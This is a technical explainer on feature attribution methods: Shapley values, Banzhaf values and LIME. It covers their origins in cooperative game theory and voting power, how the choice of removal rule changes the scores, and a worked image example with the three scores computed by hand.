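# Shapley values, Banzhaf values and LIME: choosing a method to attribute a model's output to its input features

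## What an attribution score is and where the three methods come from

A feature attribution method takes one output of a machine-learning model and gives each input feature an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to that output. The features may be columns of a table, words or passages of a text, or regions of an image. People use these scores to check a decision before acting on it, to find out what a model has learned from its training data, or to explain an automated rejection to the person who received it. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are three such methods, and none needs access to the model's inner workings. All three run the model on versions of the input with some features missing, but they combine the results differently.

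### One loan score, two features

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and gives one applicant 75. The applicant has a high income and a steady job, and wants to know how much each counted. The model outputs 40 when both facts are withheld, 50 when only the income is known, and 45 when only the job is known. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S remain. If N is the set of all features, v(N) is 75 and v of the empty set is 40, which leaves 35 points to account for.

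Adding the income to an otherwise empty application raises the score by 10. Adding it to an application that already shows the steady job raises the score by 30. Both figures are marginal contributions of income, meaning the change in v when the feature joins a particular set. They differ because income alone adds 10 points and the job alone adds 5, but having both adds another 20. Those 20 points are an interaction, of order 2 because it takes two features to produce it. If there were no interactions, a feature would contribute the same amount to every set, but when there are, an attribution method needs some rule for handling the points that belong to no single feature.

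Removing one feature at a time from the full input and recording the drop can give the features too much credit in total, or too little. In the loan example it gives income 30 points and the job 25, a total of 55 when only 35 are available. It gives too little credit when features duplicate each other. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so both values score zero, although nothing else could have produced the answer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead look at every subset of the features. If a hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer with both hidden is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and revealing the other adds nothing more. The interaction between the two values is therefore minus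 1/4. Splitting it equally takes 1/8 from each value's gain of 1/4, which leaves each with a score of 1/8.

The same failure is common with real data. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) trained a classifier to predict from personal attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Then, for 19,537 people, they replaced one feature at a time with random values. For more than half of these people, no single feature had any influence on the classification. This can happen, for example, when a classifier approves only applicants who are both old and well paid. It would still refuse a young applicant on a low income if only their age or only their income changed.

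### What each method averages or fits

Suppose the features are added one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the change in v when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Datta, Sen and Zick also describe an equivalent procedure that doesn't use an order, which is to choose how many of the other features are present, with every number equally likely, then choose a random set of that size and measure the feature's marginal contribution to it.

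The Banzhaf value comes from a simpler lottery, in which a fair coin toss decides whether each of the other features is present. It averages the marginal contribution over all outcomes, so every subset of the other features counts equally. (A weighted Banzhaf value uses a biased coin that keeps each feature with probability p.) In the loan example the two lotteries are the same, and both give income 20 points and the job 15. With many features they can differ, because most subsets are of middling size. In a model with 21 features, the 20 coins land between 6 and 14 heads about 96% of the time and produce the empty set about once in a million tries, whereas the Shapley procedure adds the feature to the empty set one time in 21. The Banzhaf value therefore mainly describes a feature's effect when roughly half the others are present, while the Shapley value gives much more weight to its effect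 when almost none or almost all of them are.

LIME gets its scores by fitting a linear model rather than by averaging marginal contributions. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the method makes many copies of the input with random features removed, runs the original model on each copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to the input. It then fits the linear model to the weighted results. The linear model can only add up one fixed number for each feature present, and those numbers, the coefficients, are the scores. The fit keeps only a limited number of features, because no reader can take in an explanation with hundreds of weights. Closer copies get more weight because a feature that matters for the model overall may not matter for this applicant, and because a complicated model that isn't linear overall may still be roughly linear near one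 input.

Shapley and Banzhaf values are defined as averages, but a linear fit like LIME's can also produce them. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a linear fit over all subsets returns exactly the Shapley values under one particular weighting. (They note that econometricians had published an equivalent formulation in 1988.) The weight is high for nearly empty and nearly complete sets, and infinite for the empty and complete sets, so the fit must match v exactly on those two. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) showed in *Kernel Banzhaf* that a linear fit with the same weight on every subset returns exactly the Banzhaf values. LIME's kernel, which turns closeness into weight, gives more weight to copies near the complete input. So it is reasonable to think of the three methods as linear summaries of the same evidence, with weights that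 determine where each summary has to be accurate. LIME also limits the number of features, which the other two do not.

### Dividing money and counting votes

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 in a paper on cooperative games. The players in such a game can earn money together, and the problem is to divide what the whole group earns. A function v gives the amount that each coalition of players could earn by itself. Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the earnings meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total. He later described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967).

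Banzhaf values come from the study of voting power. In 1946 Lionel Penrose measured a voter's power by how often that voter's choice would decide the outcome. Most later writers on the subject overlooked his paper. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, arrived at essentially the same measure in 1965. According to *Voting Power Measurement*, the subject attracted him because of its bearing on the principle of "one person, one vote" in American constitutional law. Shapley and Martin Shubik had already applied the Shapley value to voting in 1954, so the field now had two indices of power.

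A voter's power over a result can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose three party blocs hold 49, 49 and 2 seats, and a bill needs 51 votes to pass. Any two blocs can pass a bill and none can pass one alone, so the bloc with 2 seats is as powerful as the others. Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of American presidential elections, where swing states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to have more power over the result than California and Texas, which have more electors.

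The three blocs also show how the two traditions differ. A bloc is decisive when exactly one of the other two votes in favour, which happens in half of all cases, so each bloc has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. The three values sum to 1.5 because they are probabilities of being decisive, which need not add up to one. If the blocs were instead dividing a prize of one million, they could not each receive half a million. The Shapley value gives each a third.

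Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, argue that voting researchers confused these two ideas for decades. The researchers reinvented the concept of voting power several times, and in the process came to treat influence over a decision as if it were a share in a fixed payoff. This criticism concerns parliaments and councils, but it applies fairly directly to model explanations, because a loan model's output can be seen either as a sum of points contributed by the features or as a decision that each feature had some power to change.

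### From game theory to model explanations

Researchers applied Shapley values to predictive models well before they applied Banzhaf values. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used Shapley values to score the features of linear regressions whose inputs overlap, which required retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the idea to single predictions of any classifier in 2010, and the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with introducing it. They first defined the interactions between features, divided each one equally among the features involved, and then proved that the resulting scores are the Shapley values, rather than starting from Shapley's conditions.

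*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) then brought Banzhaf's index to the problem. It was motivated by people who have a credit score but cannot find out what determined it. Its measure counts how often changing one feature, with all others held fixed, changes the classification across a dataset. This count equals the unscaled Banzhaf index only when every feature has two possible values and the dataset contains every combination of them. It describes the dataset as a whole and does not explain the result for a single applicant. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) adds that the measure needs pairs of people who differ in exactly one feature, so it can assign zero influence when real data lack such pairs.

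A year later Datta, Sen and Zick removed that dependence by running the classifier on altered inputs, which also let them explain individual decisions. They combined the results using Shapley values and treated the Banzhaf index as an alternative. They recommend the Banzhaf index when one expects large sets of altered features to affect the outcome, and the Shapley value when small sets might already do so.

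LIME was published in the same year, for a purpose unrelated to game theory. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people judge whether to trust a model. One of their test models classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. For this purpose, an explanation is good if LIME's linear model behaves like the real model near the input, and it hardly matters whether the scores divide anything fairly.

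Soon afterwards, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) connected the two lines of work by observing that Shapley values fit into LIME's scheme and justify a specific way of weighting the samples. Lundberg and Lee developed this into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the family of methods and software through which most practitioners now encounter Shapley values. They grouped six existing methods, including LIME, into one class, in which an explanation is a baseline plus one number per feature. They proved that within this class only Shapley values satisfy three properties at once: the scores add up to the output, features absent from the input score zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature's contributions stay the same or grow. LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, so they violate the first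 property, the third or both.

### Whether the scores have to add up

That proof is a reason to choose Shapley values only for someone who already wants the scores to add up. Without that requirement, Banzhaf values and LIME's original weights are also options. In practice, the choice depends on how the reader of the explanation will use the scores.

If a bank tells an applicant that income added 20 points and the job 15, the applicant will add them, and a total other than 35 would look like an error or a hidden factor. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar argument for scores used as quantities, for instance when a model estimates insurance premiums from credit features. An auditor who wants to know whether a postcode could have changed a decision doesn't need scores that add up to a total. For a yes-or-no model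 in which a feature can only push towards yes, the Banzhaf value is the probability that adding the feature changes the result from no to yes, which is close to what the auditor wants to know.

Karczmarz and colleagues prefer Banzhaf values, partly because the Shapley value averages over orders of the features, and features do not arrive in any order. A 40-year-old man is the same applicant whether his age or his sex comes first. This alone would be a weak reason to reject Shapley values, because splitting each interaction equally among the features involved gives the same scores without using an order.

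Evidence from human judgement does not settle the matter either. Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited online to assign credit in two short stories, and their answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. In one story, a sickness score is 5 with either fever or cough alone and 2 with both. In the other, three men earn $5 between them because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. In both stories, people divide a total, which favours methods whose scores add up to that total. The stories also cannot distinguish Shapley from Banzhaf values, because both methods give the same scores: 1 point for each symptom, and $3, $2 and nothing for the three men.

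### The decisions in order

Datta, Sen and Zick list four choices behind any explanation of this type: the quantity to explain, the way of altering the inputs, the measure of difference between two results, and the rule for combining results across sets of features. Someone who has to produce an explanation also needs to choose settings and check the result, which gives roughly this sequence:

1. Choose the output to explain and the units to score. A classifier has a separate output for each class, and an applicant may care less about the score itself than about why a neighbour's was higher.
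2. Decide what removing a feature means. This fixes v, and every later number depends on it.
3. Choose the weighting, which includes deciding whether the scores must add up.
4. Set the method. LIME needs a kernel width and a limit on the number of features. Shapley and Banzhaf values need a plan for estimation once there are too many subsets to run, and n features have 2ⁿ of them.
5. Find out whether another method would have ranked the features differently, and if so, which ranking better matches the model's behaviour.
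6. Decide what to tell the person who will read the scores, including what "removed" meant and whether the numbers are shares of a total.

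## Deciding what it means to remove a feature

The loan example assumed that the bank's model can produce a score without the income or the job. Most models cannot, because they need a value in every column. With any of the three methods, you therefore have to decide what to put in a removed feature's column, and this decision determines v(S) for every set except the full one.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the results. Any removal rule can go with any summary, and they built more than 60 new methods by mixing the choices. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and LIME's linear fit differ only in the summary, but software packages bundle a summary with a removal rule. Someone who runs SHAP and LIME with their default settings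 on the same table of data changes both at once, and cannot tell which caused a difference in the scores. A fair comparison requires computing all three from the same v.

### Baselines, averages and matching rows

The simplest rule replaces removed features with the values of one fixed input, the baseline. If x is the input to explain, b the baseline and f the model, then v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where the features in S take their values from x and the rest take theirs from b. The baseline might be a grey image or a row of column averages. This rule needs only one run of the model for each set, but the scores depend heavily on the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a linear model that includes gender as an input and uses a baseline of all zeros. For the same man, gender scores 0 if the column codes men as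 0, and −10 if it codes men as 1, although the predictions are identical. A baseline of column averages avoids this problem, but it describes a person who is half male and half female. A feature that matches the baseline also gets no credit, so a black baseline hides the importance of black regions in an image.

Dependence on a baseline is sometimes useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests that a loan refusal could be explained using a baseline with the same age and other fixed characteristics as the applicant. The scores then cover only things the applicant could change, such as not having a high school diploma.

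The marginal rule uses many rows of the data as baselines. It copies the values of the removed features from a randomly chosen row, runs the model, and averages the output over many such rows: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. "Marginal" here refers to the marginal distribution of the removed features, not to marginal contributions. KernelSHAP uses this rule. Datta, Sen and Zick used a variant that draws each removed feature separately, which also breaks up any correlations among the removed features.

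The conditional rule averages the model's output only over rows that match the input on the features in S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If only the income is known, it averages over applicants with that income. When the features are statistically independent, the conditional and marginal rules give the same v. Real features are rarely independent, and the conditional rule is much harder to apply when they aren't. As Chen and colleagues point out, a dataset may contain almost nobody who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Accepting approximate matches or training a second model to estimate the average adds error that is hard to measure.

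Using exact matches can make the scores meaningless. If none of an applicant's values occurs elsewhere in the data, the only row that matches on any feature is the applicant's own, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit and the others add nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to data on 442 diabetes patients, all ten features got identical scores. Accepting approximate matches made the scores less sensitive to the noise, but they then depended on how close a match had to be.

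### A model that ignores one of two correlated features

Suppose half the applicants in a bank's data have both a high income and a steady job, and the other half have neither. The model outputs 100 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and it ignores the job. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives this example in different units. The table shows v and the Shapley values for an applicant who has both.

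| Removal rule | Neither kept | Income kept | Job kept | Both kept | Income's score | Job's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: an applicant with neither | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Marginal | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The marginal and conditional rules give different values only when the job is kept and the income is removed. The marginal rule draws incomes from all applicants, half of whom have high incomes, which gives 50. The conditional rule draws them only from applicants with steady jobs, who all have high incomes, which gives 100. Under the conditional rule, the job adds 50 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the job and the income each score 25, half the credit, even though the model never uses the job.

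Changing the summary would not help. The Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values here, as in the loan example. A linear fit that weights the two features alike, as LIME's does, would also give them equal positive coefficients, because the conditional v is symmetric in them. Under the marginal rule, v is additive, so a plain linear fit returns 50 and 0 whatever its weights.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is correct. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, even if the facts they represent have no effect in the world. Measuring an input's effect therefore means setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs as they would otherwise have been, which is what the marginal rule does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation because it was easier to compute. If Janzing and colleagues are right,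 SHAP should have been defined with the marginal rule, and researchers who estimated the conditional average more accurately were making the explanations worse.

In favor of the conditional rule, Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability, since it gives the expected output for someone who knows only the features in S. It can also help an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, because correlated features share the credit. But the auditor might see a score for the protected characteristic and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, conditional Shapley values give high importance to body mass index in a model of mortality risk that does not use it, because it is correlated with features that the model does use, such as arm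 circumference and blood pressure.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal scores for finding out how a model computes its output, and conditional scores for finding out which features carry information about that output. That seems right to me. A person who asks why a model refused them is normally asking about the computation, so the marginal rule is the better default for explaining a decision.

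### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that a common justification for Shapley values, the theorem that no other method satisfies Shapley's conditions, applies only once someone has chosen v. A cooperative game comes with a v, because each coalition earns a definite amount, but a model doesn't. Each removal rule produces a different v, with its own Shapley values. All three pairs of scores in the table are the unique Shapley values for their own v, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair to another.

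The conditions also apply to v, so they guarantee less about the model than they appear to. The null player axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes v, but under the conditional rule the job changes v even though it never changes the model's output. The same thing happened on the diabetes data, where Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of the ten features. The conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while replacing removed features with a baseline gave them all zero.

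Sundararajan and Najmi then proved their own uniqueness theorem, with conditions on the model itself. One is that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its score. Another is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score must not fall either. Only Shapley values with a baseline satisfy all their conditions. This is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and they accept that there may be no compelling choice. In that case they suggest averaging over random baselines, which is the marginal rule if the baselines come from the data.

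Like Shapley values, Banzhaf values and linear fits change with v. Chen and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary regression, where very different coefficients can predict equally well when inputs are correlated.

### The rule inside TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of splits such as "income above 40,000". One version uses the marginal rule. The other, called path-dependent, follows both branches when it reaches a split on a removed feature and averages their outputs in proportion to the number of training rows that went each way. The tree stores these counts, so this version needs no separate dataset.

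However, the result depends on the order of the splits. Suppose a model outputs 100 for applicants with both a high income and a steady job, and 0 for everyone else. In the training data, 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the income and 10% have only the job. One tree splits on income first and then, for high incomes, on the job. Consider an applicant with both. If only income is kept, the tree averages over the jobs of high earners, 80% of whom have a steady job, so v is 80. If only the job is kept, the tree averages over everyone's income, and v is 50. With both removed, v is 40. The Shapley values are 45 for income and 15 for the job.

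A tree that splits on the job first computes the same function, and the data give no reason to prefer either tree, but the path-dependent rule now gives income 15 and the job 45. The marginal and conditional rules give each feature 30, whichever tree is used. The path-dependent rule in effect applies the conditional rule to one feature and the marginal rule to the other, and the order of the splits determines which rule each feature gets.

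*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute exactly the same function and separate the training data almost equally well. The trees have identical marginal Shapley values, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each for a non-negligible part of the data. Filom and colleagues also showed that the path-dependent rule estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal v, even with very large datasets, although Covert and colleagues had described it as a rough approximation to the conditional rule. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives two trees with the same predictions in which one feature's path-dependent score is positive in the first and negative in the second.

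I see little reason to use the path-dependent version when a suitable dataset is available for the marginal one. Anyone who reports TreeSHAP scores should at least say which version produced them.

### Effects in the world

Janzing and colleagues consider interventions on the columns that enter the model. An applicant might care more about what would happen if they actually got a steady job, which could raise their income and so change several columns. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines scores that count a feature's total effect on the prediction, including effects that pass through other features. The value function is v(S) = E[Y | do(S = x_S)], the expected outcome Y after setting the features in S to their observed values.

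In the example where the model uses only income, suppose that steady jobs cause high incomes. Giving someone a steady job then raises the expected output to 100, and income and job score 25 each, as they do under the conditional rule. If education causes both, giving someone a steady job doesn't change their income, so income scores 50 and job scores 0. The data are the same in both cases, so collecting more data on these two features wouldn't help us tell which scores are right. We need a causal graph for that, a diagram of which features affect which. Chen and colleagues regard this requirement as the main drawback because the graph is unknown in most applications.

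A graph may still not be enough, because unmeasured common causes can make the effect of an intervention impossible to work out from the data. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that if one can work out the effect of intervening on each feature alone, one can do so for every set of features, so n checks replace up to 2ⁿ. They also reduced the computation by using the fact that many sets have the same v. For example, if education affects the outcome only through income, setting education adds nothing once income is set. Both results also apply to Banzhaf and weighted Banzhaf values.

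### How LIME switches features off

In each altered copy of the input, LIME marks a feature with a one if it is kept and a zero if it is removed. For a text, a zero means the word is deleted. For an image, LIME follows the baseline rule, so a zero means a replacement, such as a grey patch, covers the region.

For tabular data, lime, the Python package for the method, divides each numeric column into bins, by default at the quartiles, and draws new values using statistics from the training data. The indicator is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original, or has the same category in a categorical column, and 0 otherwise. Switching off a feature therefore means giving it a value from a different bin or a different category, whereas the marginal rule will sometimes draw the original value again.

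This can have a large effect on the attribution. In the example where the model uses only income, an applicant's high income can only be replaced with a low one. LIME's v is therefore 0 whenever income is off and 100 whenever it is on, and a plain linear fit gives income a coefficient of 100. The marginal rule gave it 50. The entire gap comes from the removal rule, since LIME's kernel weighting makes no difference here.

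Covert and colleagues argue that LIME's rule for tables does not fully remove a feature, because the replacement depends on the value it replaces. Two applicants who differ only in their income should look the same once their income is removed, but LIME's rule gives one of them a low income and the other a high one.

### Inputs unlike any real case

The marginal rule found v for the job alone by running the model on applicants with a steady job and a low income, but no such applicants exist in the data. A baseline can also produce inputs unlike the data, such as photographs with scattered black patches. LIME can too, because it draws the columns of a table independently. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be largely arbitrary.

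Suppose the bank has a second model that uses only the job. The two models agree on every applicant in the data, because income and job always go together. The marginal rule gives income 50 points in the first model and none in the second, while the conditional rule gives both features 25 points in both models. The marginal scores correctly identify which column each model uses, but they rely on the models' outputs for people who do not exist. Knowing which column a model uses helps the bank find errors in its software, but it may not matter if the bank wants to know how the models treat its actual customers.

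The reliance on unrealistic inputs also makes LIME and SHAP explanations open to deliberate manipulation.

Several methods make the altered inputs more realistic, but each has a drawback. For images, a generative model can fill the gap with plausible content, but the scores then also depend on that second model. Blurring a region is simpler, but as Covert and colleagues note, it does not remove large objects such as mountains. The original model can also be trained with some features missing, so that it learns to treat a blank as missing information. This addresses the problem most directly, but only someone who can retrain the model can do it.

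## Computing the three scores on one example

Suppose a classifier gives a raw score for "bicycle" to a photograph divided into four regions. Region A shows the road, B the front wheel, C the frame and D the rear wheel. Removing a region means covering it with a grey patch. The road adds 30 points whatever else is visible. The three parts of the bicycle add 100 points if all three are visible, and nothing otherwise. So v is 0 for a fully grey image, 30 for the road without a complete bicycle, 100 for the complete bicycle without the road, and 130 for the whole photograph.

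Four regions have only 16 subsets, so we can compute all three scores by hand. The methods do not all rank the same region first, so the choice of method would affect an auditor who wants to know whether the model recognises bicycles or roads.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf values

Both values average the marginal contributions of a feature i over the sets S of other features. The Shapley value is

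φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Those features can come in |S|! different orders, and the ones after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The Banzhaf value replaces this bracket with the same number for every set:

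βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The road always adds 30 points, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 30. The front wheel adds points only when the frame and rear wheel are already visible.

| Regions already visible | Points that B adds | Shapley weight of each set | Banzhaf weight of each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| A, C or D alone | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A and C, or A and D | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
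| C and D | 100 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A, C and D | 100 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The Shapley value of B is 100 × (1/12 + 1/4) = 33.3, and its Banzhaf value is 100 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 25. C and D have the same scores as B. The parts of the bicycle therefore rank above the road by Shapley value but below it by Banzhaf value.

### LIME's weighted regression

LIME chooses an intercept b₀ and a coefficient bᵢ for each region so as to minimise

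Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − b₀ − Σ bᵢ ]² + λ Σ bᵢ²

The first sum runs over the altered copies of the image, and the sum inside the bracket runs over the regions visible in that copy. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give the default kernel for images as

π(S) = exp( −d² / (2 × 0.25²) ), with d = 1 − √(|S| / n)

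Here d is the cosine distance from the original's list of ones to the copy's list of ones and zeros, and 0.25 is the kernel width.

By default LIME draws 1,000 copies, tossing a fair coin for each region, and sets λ to 1. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that the penalty has little effect when the copies far outnumber the regions, and they set it to zero in their analysis. They also prove that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of copies grows. Fair coins make every subset equally likely, so these values come from fitting all 16 subsets once, with the kernel as the only weighting. For the photograph, the weights are:

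| Regions visible | Number of subsets | Distance d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.134 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.293 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives one equation per region and one for the intercept. Subtracting A's equation from B's cancels the intercept and the other regions' coefficients, because the weights depend only on how many regions are visible. B's coefficient minus A's is therefore the weighted average of v over the copies that show B without A, minus the weighted average over the copies that show A without B.

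Four copies show B without A. Three of them have an incomplete bicycle and output 0, with weights of 0.135, 0.503 and 0.503. The fourth has the complete bicycle and outputs 100, with a weight of 0.866. The weighted average of the four outputs is 100 × 0.866 / 2.008 = 43.13. Every copy that shows A without B outputs 30, so B leads A by 13.13 points.

Two more equations fix the level of the scores. A least-squares fit with an intercept matches the weighted average of v over all copies, which is 42.848, and over the copies that show A, which is 49.068. Writing the coefficients of B, C and D as A's plus 13.13 turns these conditions into

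b₀ + 2.6133 b_A = 17.115

b₀ + 2.8511 b_A = 24.764

The solution is b_A = 32.2 and b₀ = −66.9, and each part of the bicycle gets 45.3.

| Method | A (road) | B, C and D, each | Sum of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 30 | 33.3 | 130 |
| Banzhaf | 30 | 25 | 105 |
| LIME, default image kernel | 32.2 | 45.3 | 168.1 |

LIME's scores add up to more than the photograph's 130 points, but its linear model also has a negative intercept, so it predicts 101 for the whole photograph. It predicts −67 for the grey image, where v is 0. This second error is large because the grey image has almost no weight in the fit.

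### How each method divides an interaction

Any v can be split in exactly one way into parts that each belong to a particular set of features:

v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over every set T contained in S

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R), summed over every set R contained in T

When T has k members, a(T) is an interaction of order k. For a single feature, it is what that feature adds on its own. In the loan example, a({income, job}) = 75 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 20, the extra points for having both, beyond what each adds on its own. The photograph has only two non-zero parts, 30 for A and 100 for B, C and D together.

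We can compute the Shapley and Banzhaf values separately for each part and then add them. A member of T adds a(T) only when all the other k − 1 members are already present. In a random order, the member comes last among the k with probability 1/k, so its Shapley value from this part is a(T)/k. If a fair coin flip decides whether each feature is present, the other members are all present with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so its Banzhaf value from this part is a(T)/2ᵏ⁻¹.

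| Order of the interaction | Shapley share for each member | Banzhaf share for each member | Banzhaf total for all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | about 1/50 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore equal whenever v has no interaction among three or more features, which is why they gave the same scores for the loan. Higher-order interactions usually make the values differ, although the differences can cancel. Suppose four features have an interaction of 1 for every group of three and −2 for all four together. Each feature belongs to three of the groups of three, so its Shapley value is 3 × 1/3 − 2/4 = 1/2 and its Banzhaf value is 3 × 1/4 − 2/8 = 1/2.

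Shapley and Banzhaf values cannot rank three features differently. The two methods differ only in how they divide interactions among three or more features, and three features have only one such interaction. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of it and the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter, so every feature's two scores differ by the same amount, a twelfth of the interaction. The rankings could differ in the photograph example only because it had a fourth region. In the example with three party blocs, each bloc had a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2. Each pair of blocs has an interaction of 1, and the three together have an interaction of −2 because a third bloc adds nothing to a winning pair. A twelfth of −2 is −1/6, which is the difference between 1/3 and 1/2.

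Interactions with different signs can also hide a feature. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, work through this function of five features, where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing:

v = 8 − x₁ + 5x₂ − x₁x₅ + 4x₃x₅ − 6x₂x₄x₅ + 2x₁x₂x₃x₄

Feature 5 appears in three terms, but its Banzhaf value is −1/2 + 4/2 − 6/4 = 0. So a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output, with effects that cancel on average. The Shapley value of feature 5 is −1/2 + 4/2 − 6/3 = −1/2. Features 1 and 4 have the same Banzhaf value, −1.25, but their Shapley values are −1 and −1.5.

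### Placing the methods on one scale

In a weighted Banzhaf value, where each other feature is present with probability p, the chance that k − 1 particular features are all present is pᵏ⁻¹. The formula becomes

weighted Banzhaf value of i = Σ a(T) × pᵏ⁻¹, summed over every set T that contains i

In the photograph, the road scores 30 at every p and each part of the bicycle scores 100p². At p = 0, a part's score is the effect of adding it to the grey image, which is 0 points. At p = 1, it is the effect of covering that part in the whole photograph, which is 100 points. Setting p = 1 is therefore the same as removing one feature at a time, the method that gave the loan's features too much credit in total. Setting p = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. Each part scores more than the road when p exceeds about 0.548, the value at which 100p² = 30.

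The Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1. To see why, suppose each region appears at a random moment between 0 and 1. The regions then appear in a random order, as the Shapley value requires. If B appears at moment p, each other region is already visible with probability p, independently of the rest. Averaging 100p² over all p gives 33.3, and in general the average of pᵏ⁻¹ is 1/k, the share in the table above.

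Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that the Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value, can be found by averaging over unknown probabilities. The average is the Shapley value if all features share the same unknown p, and the Banzhaf value if each feature has its own independent unknown probability. For the front wheel, the first case averages p × p, which gives 1/3, while the second multiplies two separate averages of 1/2, which gives 1/4. The Shapley value is higher because the frame and the rear wheel are more likely to be visible together when they share the same p.

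Other ways of averaging over p give other methods. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes every semivalue as an average over p. A weighted Banzhaf value puts all the weight on one p, the Shapley value spreads it evenly, and the Beta Shapley values can put more of it towards one end. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses a geometric description for decision trees. Averaging v over the coin tosses extends it to features that are partly present. A weighted Banzhaf value is then the slope of the extended v as one feature becomes more present, and the Banzhaf value is the slope at the midpoint, where every feature is half present.

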